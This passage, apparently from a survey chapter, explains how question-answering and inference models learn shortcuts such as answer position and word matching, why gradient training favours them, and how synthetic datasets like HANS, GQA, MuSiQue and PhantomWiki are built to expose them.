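A weight of 0 removes the limited model from the combination, and a larger weight gives it more influence. In the same test, this method gave the suggested label 34.5%.

The learned weight greatly improved the results of Ko and colleagues, whose limited model was a simple rule. The rule sets log b to 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others, which multiplies the odds of a first-sentence word by only about 2.7. This is much too weak when every training answer is in the first sentence, and the plain product raised BERT's F1 only from 37.48 to 42.24. The learned weight averaged 7.42, which raises the factor from 2.7 to about 1,700. F1 then reached 81.64, close to the 85.06 from training on a random sample of the same size.

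### What debiasing gains and loses

Correcting for relative position produced smaller gains. The table shows the results of learned-mixin with the position-only model when all training questions had d ≤ −1. Bold again marks positions that occurred in training.

| Training method | d ≤ −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | d ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | **78.17** | **88.34** | **88.38** | 67.82 | 71.62 | 77.22 | 69.54 |
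| With position-only model | **77.00** | **86.72** | **86.25** | 74.26 | 82.66 | 82.81 | 75.94 |
| Change | −1.17 | −1.62 | −2.13 | +6.44 | +11.04 | +5.59 | +6.40 |

The model gained 6 to 11 points on unfamiliar positions and lost 1 to 2 on familiar ones. At d = 1, the gain recovered about half of the original drop. When the model was trained only on questions at d ≥ 1, the gains were 3 to 8 points and the losses 1 to 5.

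The choice of limited model also matters. When Shinoda and colleagues replaced the position-only model with a fixed rule about where answers occur and used the plain product, F1 at d = 1 fell to 25.23, far below the score from ordinary training.

Some loss on familiar positions is expected, because the main model no longer uses a cue that often works there. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) proposes a different method, confidence regularisation, to reduce this loss. It makes the model less confident on training examples that a shortcut can solve. In tests on three tasks other than question answering, the method improved out-of-distribution scores while keeping the original performance.

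The evidence that debiasing helps is much weaker for ordinary training data. After training on all of SQuAD with the position-only model, BERT scored 82.48 at d ≤ −3 and 81.21 at d ≥ 3, almost the same as without that model. Either the method failed to remove the reliance on nearness, or the remaining gap comes from real differences in difficulty.

Shinoda and colleagues found that F1 rose from 67.11 to 80.44 on questions that share no words with the passage. But there are only 15 such questions, so the gain is equivalent to getting two more completely right, and the researchers call the conclusion unreliable.

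Mikula and colleagues found that a model can improve clearly on other datasets without relying less on distance. They used confidence regularisation to reduce BERT's reliance on distance and tested the model on three out-of-distribution datasets. F1 rose by 2.8 points on average and by 7.5 on NaturalQuestions, but the measured reliance on distance also rose, by 1.1 points, so the improvement had some other cause.

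Another method repeated training questions from the smaller group, such as those with distant answers, until both groups were equally common. This was the only method that reduced measured reliance on every shortcut it targeted, but when it targeted distance, it raised F1 on the other datasets by at most 1.3 points.

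## Why training favours the shortcut

Training changes a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a quantity called the loss. For most question-answering models, the loss on a question is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The loss does not depend on how the model arrived at p. If a shortcut and the intended solution give the same answer to every training question, both can bring the loss close to zero, and the data do not favour either. Which one the model learns then depends on the design of the network, its starting weights and the procedure that changes them.

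Most real datasets contain some anti-shortcut examples, which push training toward the intended solution, though the push can be weak.

### Five thousand exceptions

Suppose each question in a training set has two candidate answers, and a shortcut picks the wrong one for 5% of the questions. An untrained model gives each candidate a probability of 0.5. A model that uses only the shortcut gets the lowest loss by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.95, because the shortcut is right 95% of the time.

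| Total loss (natural logarithms) | Untrained model | Shortcut learned |
|---|---|---|
| 95,000 questions the shortcut solves | 65,800 | 4,900 |
| 5,000 anti-shortcut examples | 3,500 | 15,000 |
| All questions | 69,300 | 19,900 |

Learning the shortcut removes 71% of the loss. The 5,000 exceptions account for all of the remaining errors and three quarters of the remaining loss.

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. In this example, each question pulls the model towards its correct answer with a strength of 1 − p. At the start, all 100,000 questions pull towards the intended solution with a strength of 0.5, or 50,000 in total. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the total falls by 81% to 95,000 × 0.05 + 5,000 × 0.95 = 9,500, although the model has not yet learned any of the intended solution.

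The remaining pull away from the shortcut may still be enough to make the model learn the structure of the text. But a large network can also memorise the 5,000 exceptions, for example by linking an unusual name in each passage to its answer. The training loss then drops to nearly zero and the pull disappears. Such a model scores 100% on its training questions and about 95% on new questions from the same source, but it gets new questions wrong when the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

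*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of memorisation on a small artificial problem. A misleading feature matched the correct label in 90% of training examples and was scaled up so that the model would learn it quickly. A second feature indicated the label reliably but was slower to learn. The model learned the misleading feature first, then shifted to the reliable one and got the remaining 10% right. When each example also contained its own random noise, the model used the noise to memorise those exceptions and continued to follow the misleading feature on new examples.

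Even without memorisation, the shift away from the shortcut can take a long time. In a similar problem in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021), the model's accuracy stayed for many steps at exactly the level that the misleading feature allows, and for longer when exceptions were rarer.

### Two versions of the same question

To study this in reading tests, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, built two datasets from SQuAD. (This is a different Lai from the one who made RACE.) Every question has a shortcut version and a challenging version that requires the model to recognise a paraphrase. In one dataset, the shortcut is type matching. The researchers made it as follows:

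1. They kept questions beginning with "who", "when" or "where" if the sentence with the answer contained no other candidate of the right type.
2. They reworded each question by machine translation from English to German to Chinese and back to English. They dropped it if more than a quarter of its content words still appeared in the answer sentence.
3. They left the passage whole for the challenging version. For the shortcut version, they deleted every other sentence that contained a candidate of the right type.

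One question is "When did Luther graduate?" In the full passage, Luther enters university in 1501 and receives his master's degree in 1506, so a model has to connect graduating with receiving a degree. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about 1501, so 1506 is the only date.

In the other dataset, the shortcut is word matching. The challenging passage gives the answer only in a reworded sentence. The shortcut passage also includes the original sentence, which repeats at least three quarters of the question's content words.

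Lai and colleagues trained BERT on one version at a time to measure how hard each was to learn. On the type-matching dataset, BERT reached an F1 of 90% on its training questions after 250 steps with the shortcut version and 350 with the challenging one. They then blocked some of the units in BERT's last layer, which pass information to the part that selects the answer. BERT needed 96 working units to reach 91% on the shortcut version and 384 on the challenging one. The pattern was the same on the word-matching dataset.

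The researchers next mixed the two versions in training. As the share of shortcut questions rose from 0% to 90%, BiDAF's F1 on challenging test questions of the type-matching dataset fell from 69% to 55%, while its score on shortcut questions hardly changed. BERT also got worse at challenging questions. When 90% of the training questions were shortcut questions, BiDAF learned to answer them within about 300 steps, and its score on challenging questions then barely moved for another 800. When 10% were shortcut questions, the gap between the two scores peaked at 27 points and later narrowed to 24.

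Lai and colleagues suggest that the few unsolved questions were not enough to make the model learn the harder skill. That fits the arithmetic above, but part of the drop may come from a lack of data. At 90% shortcut questions, a training set of 6,306 contains only about 630 challenging ones, which may be too few to learn paraphrasing from even without a shortcut. Training a model on those 630 alone would separate the two explanations. The gap between the scores also overstates how much the models use the shortcut, because a passage with only one date is easier for any reader.

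Something similar may happen when language models learn from general text. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested saved copies of OLMo2 from different stages of training. Accuracy on prompts containing a negation fell sharply early in training, then recovered and levelled off. We would expect this pattern if the model first learned to answer as though the negation were absent.

### Which shortcuts models prefer

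A dataset often allows several shortcuts at once. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda and colleagues compared three for extractive questions: answer position (taking the answer from the first sentence), type matching (choosing the passage's only candidate of the right type), and word matching (taking the answer from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question).

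In one experiment, BERT and RoBERTa were trained on questions that could be solved by any of three shortcuts (answer position, word matching or type matching), then tested on questions that only one shortcut or none could solve. On both SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, both models did best on the questions that only answer position could solve. They also did better on questions that only word matching or only type matching could solve than on those that no shortcut could, so they had learned a mixture of all three.

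The multiple-choice experiments used RACE and ReClor, a test of logical reasoning. One shortcut is to choose an option containing a word that is unusually common in correct options, such as "and" in RACE. Another is to choose the option with the largest share of its words in the passage and question. Early in training, the models relied more on word overlap, perhaps because they can compare words from the start but need hundreds of steps to learn which word is unusually common in correct options. By the end of training, they relied more on that word.

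To measure how easy each shortcut is to learn, Shinoda and colleagues estimated a description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the correct answers to someone who has the questions. They trained a model on the first 0.1% of a dataset and had it predict the answers in the next 0.1%, then retrained it on the first 0.2% and had it predict the answers in the next 0.2%, and so on. Each answer takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer, so a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a probability of 1/8 takes three. A model that learns quickly soon gives the correct answers high probabilities, which keeps the total low. The table gives the description lengths, in thousands of bits, for sets of questions that only one shortcut solves.

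| Shortcut that works | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | NaturalQuestions, BERT | NaturalQuestions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

Answer position had the lowest total in three of the four columns. The exception is RoBERTa on SQuAD, which learned word matching more easily but still preferred answer position when all three shortcuts worked. For multiple choice, the telltale word had the lower total in every case. Ease of learning therefore predicts most of the preferences.

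The researchers then varied the share of anti-shortcut examples in training sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 RACE questions. BERT scored equally well on shortcut and anti-shortcut questions at these shares:

| Shortcut | Anti-shortcut share needed for equal scores |
|---|---|
| Answer position | 70% |
| Telltale word | 80% |
| Word overlap with the option | 90% |
| Word matching | Not reached at almost any share |
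| Type matching | Not reached at almost any share |

The figure for answer position fits Ko and colleagues' finding that BERT did equally well on both groups after training on all of SQuAD, where 68% of answers are outside the first sentence.

Shinoda and colleagues conclude that shortcuts that are easier to learn need fewer anti-shortcut examples to offset them. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the two groups must be equally hard for equal scores to show that a model has dropped a shortcut. For type matching they are not equally hard, as with Lai and colleagues' single-date passages, so a gap could remain even in a model that does not use the shortcut. Shinoda and colleagues also cite a study of grammatical tasks by Lovering and colleagues (2021) that seems to show the opposite: the easier it was to extract a misleading cue, the more counterexamples a model needed.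 The two results do not directly conflict, because Lovering and colleagues measured when errors on the counterexamples became rare, not when two scores became equal.

### Simplicity, starvation and availability

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature, or a property of the input that a model can use, is by counting the cuts needed to separate two classes. A feature needs one cut if all its positive values belong to one class and all its negative values to the other, and six if the classes alternate in seven bands.

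In one experiment, one feature needed a single cut and was right 95% of the time, while each of the others needed six cuts and was always right. The networks used only the one-cut feature. They scored between 98% and 100% on the training data but only 94% to 95% on new data, as we would expect if they had learned the shortcut and memorised the exceptions. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the others and scored 100%.

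The question-answering results fit a milder version of this theory. BERT needed fewer training steps and fewer units to learn the shortcut questions, but the models trained by Shinoda and colleagues learned several shortcuts at once, not only the simplest. It is also unclear how to count cuts for a rule such as "choose the only date".

Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for such preferences. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, define it mathematically. If sᵢ is the strength of feature i in the training data and zⱼ is the trained network's response to feature j, then feature i starves feature j when

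dzⱼ / d(sᵢ²) < 0.

Strengthening one feature makes the network respond less to the other. Pezeshki and colleagues prove this for two interacting features of unequal strength, with two classes and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly. The fall from 50,000 to 9,500 in the example above illustrates the idea. However, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training.

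In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) measured the gradients and found that exceptions to a shortcut can be more effective when there are fewer of them. They trained small networks to tell whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. The table shows the percentage of 30 training runs in which the network at some point correctly answered every test example where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

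| Training examples the shortcut solves | One-layer network | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

At 90%, the exceptions produced a gradient roughly 9 to 27 times as large as that from the other examples, which the networks already answered correctly. Chou and Hoang suggest that the larger network had room to learn the true rule alongside the shortcut, while the smaller one did not. This counts against the general claim that a few exceptions cannot make a network learn a harder rule. But on one of their four tasks, a one-layer network did better than every two-layer network, so the role of size is uncertain.

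The multiple-choice results are also hard to explain with a simple account of starvation. Word overlap was ahead early in training, but that early lead did not stop the models from later relying more on the telltale word.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that Pezeshki and colleagues' notion of strength combines. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the correct label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. The researchers set the two independently in artificial data. One feature was right 90% of the time, and another was right 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as large. Networks relied on the larger signal more than the best possible classifier would. Linear models showed almost none of this bias, but adding a single non-linear layer produced it, and further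 layers made it worse.

The distinction between how available a cue is and how well it predicts the answer helps explain why a model can learn a shortcut that often fails. For example, the flag that marks the question's words for FastQA makes them highly available without changing how well they predict the answer. Availability is hard to measure in real text, however. If the only evidence that a cue is available is that models learn it, availability does not explain why they learn it. The artificial data avoid this problem because the researchers chose the size of the signal in advance.

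Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the amount of training data to the theory. They assume that a network behaves as if it were minimising

L + N × c,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe a solution, N is the number of training examples and c is the average number of bits needed to correct its predictions. A shortcut has a small L, but its errors make c larger. If a shortcut is right 95% of the time, c is about 0.29 bits. If the intended solution makes no errors and takes 20,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the better choice above about 70,000 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, the threshold rises to about 250,000.

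The researchers tested such predictions on images of digits with misleading colours or patterns. The predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with the points at which networks actually changed features, but the networks changed gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch. More data was not always better, because with enough of it the networks moved from the digits' shapes to complex patterns that predicted the training labels even better but were less reliable on other data.

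### Is the data or the learner at fault?

When Lai and colleagues and Shah and colleagues removed the shortcut, the same kinds of network learned the harder solution. This supports the view that the data is responsible for shortcut learning.

Other experiments keep the data the same and change the model. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used images that combine a handwritten digit with a photograph, where either part is enough to identify the class. Shah and colleagues had found that several standard networks used only the digit in such images, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. The 2025 study changed the activation function, the operation that each unit applies to its input. One version made the network rely more on the digits, and another made it rely more on the photographs.

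Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty for large output scores to the loss. They trained networks to classify digits as low or high. The digits' colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with the ordinary loss and 68.4% with the penalty, compared with 73.0% for a network trained without colour. They used the test conditions to choose the strength of the penalty, so it might help less when the person training the network does not know about the colour. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a preference for shortcuts can persist with this penalty.

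In question answering, a model's starting weights also affect how much it relies on shortcuts. Shinoda and colleagues studied three shortcuts and found that RoBERTa did better than BERT, which has the same design, on questions that none of the shortcuts solves. Mikula and colleagues found that models with more parameters and more pretraining (general training on text before training on questions) usually relied less on shortcuts. Marty and colleagues suggest this is because a pretrained model has already learned part of what the intended solution requires, so it needs fewer examples to learn the rest.

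Whether the data or the learner is to blame for a shortcut depends on whether the training data contain exceptions to it. If the shortcut solves every training question, a different learner may find a different solution, but someone has to add examples or build in a preference to favour the intended one. If there are exceptions, they are evidence against the shortcut, and a learner that merely memorises them does worse than it could, even on new questions from the same source. Shah and colleagues' networks lost about five points this way, a loss caused by the learner.

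## How synthetic datasets make distance and structure disagree

In human-written text, an answer's distance from the question's words tends to change along with the wording and the difficulty, so researchers can rarely vary one without the others. In a synthetic dataset, a program generates the items, so researchers can choose the facts, their order and their wording separately. They can therefore make as many anti-shortcut examples as they need.

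### Shuffling the key and the box

The passage about the key consists of the sentences "The key is in the box", "The box is in the kitchen" and "The lamp is in the garage". A program can print them in six orders. The table identifies each sentence by its subject and gives the distance in words from "key" to each room.

| Order | To "kitchen" | To "garage" | Nearest room |
|---|---|---|---|
| key, box, lamp | 10 | 16 | kitchen |
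| key, lamp, box | 16 | 10 | garage |
| box, key, lamp | 2 | 10 | kitchen |
| lamp, key, box | 10 | 2 | garage |
| box, lamp, key | 8 | 2 | garage |
| lamp, box, key | 2 | 8 | kitchen |

The nearest room is the right one in three of the six orders, which is no better than guessing between two rooms. Swapping the box sentence with the lamp sentence puts each room where the other was, so it turns every order in which the rule succeeds into one in which it fails. The same argument applies to any rule that uses only the positions of "key" and the rooms, such as "take the first room".

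Printing every passage in the same unhelpful order would not prevent shortcuts. If the order were always key, lamp, box, the nearest room would always be wrong, but a network could learn to choose the farther one.

Shuffling a small share of the passages doesn't help much either. Suppose 90% of the passages keep the natural order (key, box, lamp) and the program draws the rest evenly from all six orders. The nearest-room rule is right on all of the first group and half of the second, so it scores 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 95%.

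When all six orders are equally common, distance no longer helps, but another shortcut works on every item. The box is the subject of one sentence and also appears in the sentence about the key, while the lamp appears only once. The right room is always in the sentence whose subject also appears in another sentence, so a model can find it without reading the question.

The program can fix this by giving the wrong room its own chain, called a decoy chain. It replaces the lamp sentence with "The lamp is in the bag" and "The bag is in the garage", so both rooms are in sentences whose subjects also appear in another sentence. The four sentences can be ordered in 24 ways, and the nearest-room rule is right in 12 of them, by the same swapping argument. If the program also asks where the lamp is, each passage has two questions with different answers, and a model that ignores the question can get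 only one of them right.

The program also has to draw new objects, containers and rooms for each passage. Otherwise a model could memorise that keys are in kitchens.

A model can still answer with a simple rule, by finding the sentence about the key and taking the room from the sentence that mentions the same container. For a chain of two facts, this is the intended solution. It fails if the key is in the box, the box is in the drawer and the drawer is in the kitchen, because the sentence about the kitchen doesn't mention the box. Longer chains can therefore test whether a model has learned to repeat the lookup or only a fixed two-step pattern.

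### The general procedure

The same steps apply to other shortcuts:

1. Write the intended solution as a program, and do the same for every rival rule anyone can think of.
2. Generate the facts first and compute the answer from them. Only then turn the facts into sentences.
3. Vary the distance between the question's words and the candidates independently of which candidate is right.
4. Run every rival rule on the finished dataset and check that it scores at chance. With two candidates and 1,000 random items, a useless rule will usually score between 47% and 53%. Partial-input tests can reveal shortcuts that nobody listed.
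5. Keep some longer chains out of the training data and use them only for testing.
6. Report separate scores for items on which the rules agree and items on which they disagree.

Researchers can apply the third step to the test alone or to the training data as well. Suppose they train a network only on passages in the natural order and test it on all the orders. Proximity and chain-following both fit the training data perfectly, so the test shows which one the network learned. If the network fails, it learned the shortcut even though following the chain would have worked equally well in training, but this doesn't show that it was unable to learn the chain.

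When the network trains on all the orders from the start, the shortcut no longer works, so the test shows whether the network can learn the chain at all, but not what it would have done with ambiguous data. Lai and colleagues' paired questions allow training mixtures between these two extremes.

Researchers can also plant a shortcut of known strength. *Bad Genius* (2026) does this in Syn-Ledger, a test in which a system has to find evidence in a collection of files. Features such as a short file name or a high search rank tend to mark the evidence, and each feature is present in 56 of the 64 evidence documents. A system can exploit these features instead of identifying the evidence from the documents' contents.

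### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. HANS targets three shortcuts that make a model answer "implied" too readily. The table's last two columns show how many examples in MNLI, a standard training set, support and contradict each shortcut. The counts for lexical overlap include those for the other two shortcuts, which are special cases of it.

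| Shortcut | Treats the second sentence as implied if | Example where it fails | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | all its words are in the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | it is an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | it is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

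For each shortcut, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. A model that always follows the shortcuts scores 100% on the half where they give the right answer and 0% on the other half.

They also tried to keep out other clues. If "The student read the book" were paired with "The book read the student", a model could reject the second sentence because it is absurd, so they chose nouns and verbs that make sense in every combination. When a template depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MNLI.

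Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right on sentence pairs where the shortcuts give the correct answer. On pairs where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, most of the models' scores were below 10%, while guessing would score 50%. Online workers scored 75% on the first group, where one sentence implies the other, and 77% on the second, so the second group is not harder for people.

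BERT misclassified every pair in which the subject and object were swapped, but this result comes from a single trained copy. McCoy, Min and Linzen later trained 100 copies, whose accuracy on such pairs varied widely.

MNLI is close to the ambiguous kind of training data. It has 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap shortcut, but 133 of them have a negation only in the first sentence, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn a separate rule for those 133 and keep using the shortcut on other pairs.

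To find out whether the models could do better, McCoy and colleagues retrained them on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs with the same structure as those in HANS, an addition of about 8%. The retrained models generally did very well on HANS, except for one that ignores word order, which still failed where the order matters. The other models were able to learn the distinctions, but MNLI alone had not provided enough training signal for them to do so.

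### GQA

Some shortcuts come from how common certain answers are. Most tomatoes are red, so a model can often answer a question about a tomato's colour without looking at the picture. Hudson and Manning (2019) tried to limit this shortcut in GQA, a dataset of generated questions about 113,018 photographs. Each photograph has a scene graph, which records the objects in it, their properties and their relations.

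Every question also has a functional program, the series of operations that leads to the answer. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the program selects the tables, keeps the white one, moves to the apple on it and returns the apple's colour.

The programs let the researchers sort the questions into groups, such as all questions about colour or only those about the colour of apples. Within each group, they discarded many of the questions with common answers. They kept the answers in the same order of frequency, so the most common answer stayed the most common but by a smaller margin. This and further filtering cut the dataset from 22 million questions to 1.7 million.

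| Method | Accuracy on GQA |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the narrow question group | 31.3% |
| Network that sees only the question | 41.1% |
| Best network tested, with question and picture | 54.1% |
| People | 89.3% |

Guessing still works fairly well, partly by design. Hudson and Manning consider an educated guess legitimate when there is no other information, and they wanted to keep some real-world tendencies in the data. The best network's 54.1% should therefore be compared with the 41.1% achieved by guessing rather than with zero.

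Researchers can also use the programs to check whether a model's answers contradict each other. A model that answers that an apple is red should not then answer that it is green. The best network was right 81.6% of the time on questions whose answers followed from its earlier correct answers, compared with 98.4% for people.

Balancing the answers leaves other clues in place. In *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (2021), Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues changed one element of a question so that the answer changed too. For example, "Is there a fence near the puddle?" became "Is there a wall near the puddle?" They took the new answer from the scene graph. Accuracy fell from 64.9% to 51.5% for one network and from 83.9% to 67.2% for another.

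People's accuracy fell by only about four points, mostly because of errors in the scene graphs. When the researchers added 80,000 changed questions to the training data, the networks reached 68.4% and 77.2% on the changed test questions. Bitton and colleagues ask whether any dataset can prevent all shortcuts. The argument about swapping the key and the box comes close to ruling out shortcuts based on position, but it doesn't cover other kinds.

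### MuSiQue

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) used a program to choose the structure of the questions in *MuSiQue* and people to word them. They started with single questions from five existing datasets and looked for pairs in which the answer to the first appears in the second. The answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so that question can be joined to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" to make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

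Many such pairs have the weakness of the bonobo question in HotpotQA, where a model can skip the first step. Trivedi and colleagues explain the problem with a calculation. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, so it follows all k steps correctly with probability pᵏ. Suppose it can also answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability r, however long the chain is. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, following every step succeeds more often than skipping when there are two steps (0.81), but less often when there are four (0.66). In a good dataset, r is smaller than pᵏ.

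To test each second question, the researchers hid the name that linked it to the first question. They gave models the remaining text, such as "Who succeeded ___?", with the right paragraph and nine distractors. They rejected the question if the models could still find the answer, and only 26.5% of second questions passed. The first questions had to be hard to answer without their paragraph, and 74.5% passed.

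The researchers then joined the remaining pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four steps, and online workers turned these into 24,814 natural questions. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors come from the paragraphs that answer the original single-step questions, so a model cannot recognise the useful paragraphs by their style. No single-step question, answer or supporting paragraph appears in both the training and test sets.

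The next table gives F1 without each of these precautions for a model that answers from one paragraph and a model that reads them all.

| Version of the dataset | One paragraph | All paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| No filter for skipped steps | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| Random split into training and test | 85.1 | 87.3 |

The one-paragraph model scored 64.8 on HotpotQA with a training set of about the same size. The filter seems to explain much of the difference, although a program worded the questions in the unfiltered version, which may also have affected the scores. The random split had the largest effect because it let models remember parts of the test from training.

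The filter removes only the shortcuts that the filtering models found. Trivedi and colleagues found that the same filter, using models trained on the finished dataset, would have rejected another 21% of the second questions. The model that reads all the paragraphs also scored about 42 whether a question had two, three or four steps. A system that carried out the steps one at a time fell from 57.9 to 47.9 to 28.1 as the number of steps increased, as we would expect from the formula pᵏ. The first model's flat score suggests that it often didn't follow the whole chain.

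Researchers still use MuSiQue. For example, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests models on the dataset's 2,417 answerable development questions. The usual score counts only the final answer, so a model can get credit even if it gets an intermediate step wrong. *Omanic* (2026) addresses this with 967 four-step questions that come with a human-checked answer for every step.

### Programs that generate a new test each time

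A fixed dataset can end up in a model's training text. Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomWiki*, therefore published a program that invents a new world for each test. It works as follows:

1. The program generates family trees and friendships for a chosen number of fictional people, and gives each person a date of birth, a job and a hobby.
2. It writes a short article about each person from templates, such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching."
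3. It builds questions from a small grammar. One rule turns "Who is R?" into "Who is the friend of R?", and the program can apply it repeatedly to get "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?"
4. It translates each question into Prolog, a programming language for logic, which finds every correct answer from the facts.

PhantomWiki's articles mention only close relatives, so "nephew" takes two steps, from a person to a sibling and from the sibling to a son. "Second cousin" takes five. The number of steps measures a question's difficulty independently of how well any model does. CLUTRR, an older generator of family stories, puts all the facts for a question in one text, while PhantomWiki spreads them over separate articles.

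PhantomWiki prevents a model from answering with remembered facts, but new names alone do not remove shortcuts in the text. Checking for those shortcuts still requires running rival rules on the generated questions. The same applies to *EnigmaForge* (2026), which uses a hidden set of facts to generate puzzles that each have exactly one solution. The model receives fragments of a record, such as invoices and witness remarks, and must work out what the question is before answering it. *SynthWorlds* (2025) uses parallel collections of documents to separate reasoning from stored knowledge.

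Generators also make it easy to reserve larger questions for testing. *CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) builds questions from networks of linked facts in DBpedia, a database based on Wikipedia. A model has to translate each question into a database query. For example, it might be given "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" and a separate question about the parent of Malia Obama, then have to translate a question that combines both conditions.

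The researchers made three versions of the dataset, in which the training questions covered up to 75%, 50% or 25% of the links in the full networks. F1 on the held-out questions was 0.45, 0.26 and 0.09, respectively. Even when the input contained all the information needed for the query, F1 on the easiest version did not exceed 0.57, so missing information cannot fully explain the low scores.

### What template language costs

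An obvious criticism of generated text is that people don't write like this. A model may fail because the sentences are strange, or succeed because there are so few kinds of sentence to learn. Hudson and Manning make the second complaint about CLEVR, an earlier dataset of questions about computer-drawn objects, because it has so few objects and properties that a model could memorise all the combinations.

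Templates can also introduce new shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on most of the HANS templates and tested it on the ones they had left out. It handled some new templates well but got 0% on pairs where a passive sentence implied the second sentence. The training data contained passives that did not imply the second sentence, so BERT had probably learned to label passives "not implied".

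The order of the facts can also be a clue. The generator in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) deliberately places facts out of their logical order, among similar distractors, but for three-step questions the order is always second, third, first, at regular intervals. The third fact, which contains the answer, is therefore always about halfway through the text. A network trained on these passages could learn this pattern, though the existing language models used in the study had little chance to, because they were not trained on the passages.

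Reporting separate scores partly answers the criticism that synthetic sentences are strange. All the sentences in HANS come from templates, yet models scored nearly 100% on one half and close to zero on the other. Strangeness alone would not produce that gap, which a single average of about 50% would have hidden.

More natural wording also has drawbacks. When Gong and colleagues had a language model write the PhantomWiki articles, they found factual errors that would make some of the computed answers wrong. MuSiQue's human wording avoids the monotony of templates, but it cost about $11,000 and can't be regenerated automatically.

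Whether practice on templates helps with ordinary text seems to depend on the kind of training. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on generated arithmetic problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the answer is right.

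| Model and training | Generated problems, accuracy (%) | HotpotQA, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, before training | 2.4 | 35.7 |
| Smaller model, imitation | 77.4 | 40.0 |
| Smaller model, reward | 64.5 | 47.9 |
| Larger model, before training | 13.5 | 59.4 |
| Larger model, imitation | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| Larger model, reward | 85.3 | 66.6 |

Both models learned to solve the generated problems by imitation, but their HotpotQA scores improved little or not at all. When trained with rewards, both models improved on both tests. Rewarding only the answer format raised the smaller model's HotpotQA score by about 2 points and the larger model's by about 5. Rewarding correct answers raised the scores by about 12 and 7 points, respectively. Better formatting may therefore explain most of the larger model's gain, but not the smaller model's.

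HotpotQA is a weak test of whether the models learned to combine facts, since many of its questions can be answered without doing so. Kabra and colleagues found better evidence on MuSiQue, where training with rewards on PhantomWiki also raised scores. They also found that the smaller model's written reasoning contained the correct intermediate answers more often as training went on. Training on real questions still worked better than training on generated ones.

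## What networks do on synthetic tasks

Researchers have used synthetic tasks to compare the answers that networks give and to trace how the networks compute them.

### The bAbI tasks

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a set of 20 tasks that each test one skill, such as counting, negation or combining two facts. A program simulates a small world in which characters walk between places, pick things up and put them down. It writes a sentence for each action and computes the answers from the state of the world. The vocabulary has only 150 words, and a typical task has four characters, six places and three objects.

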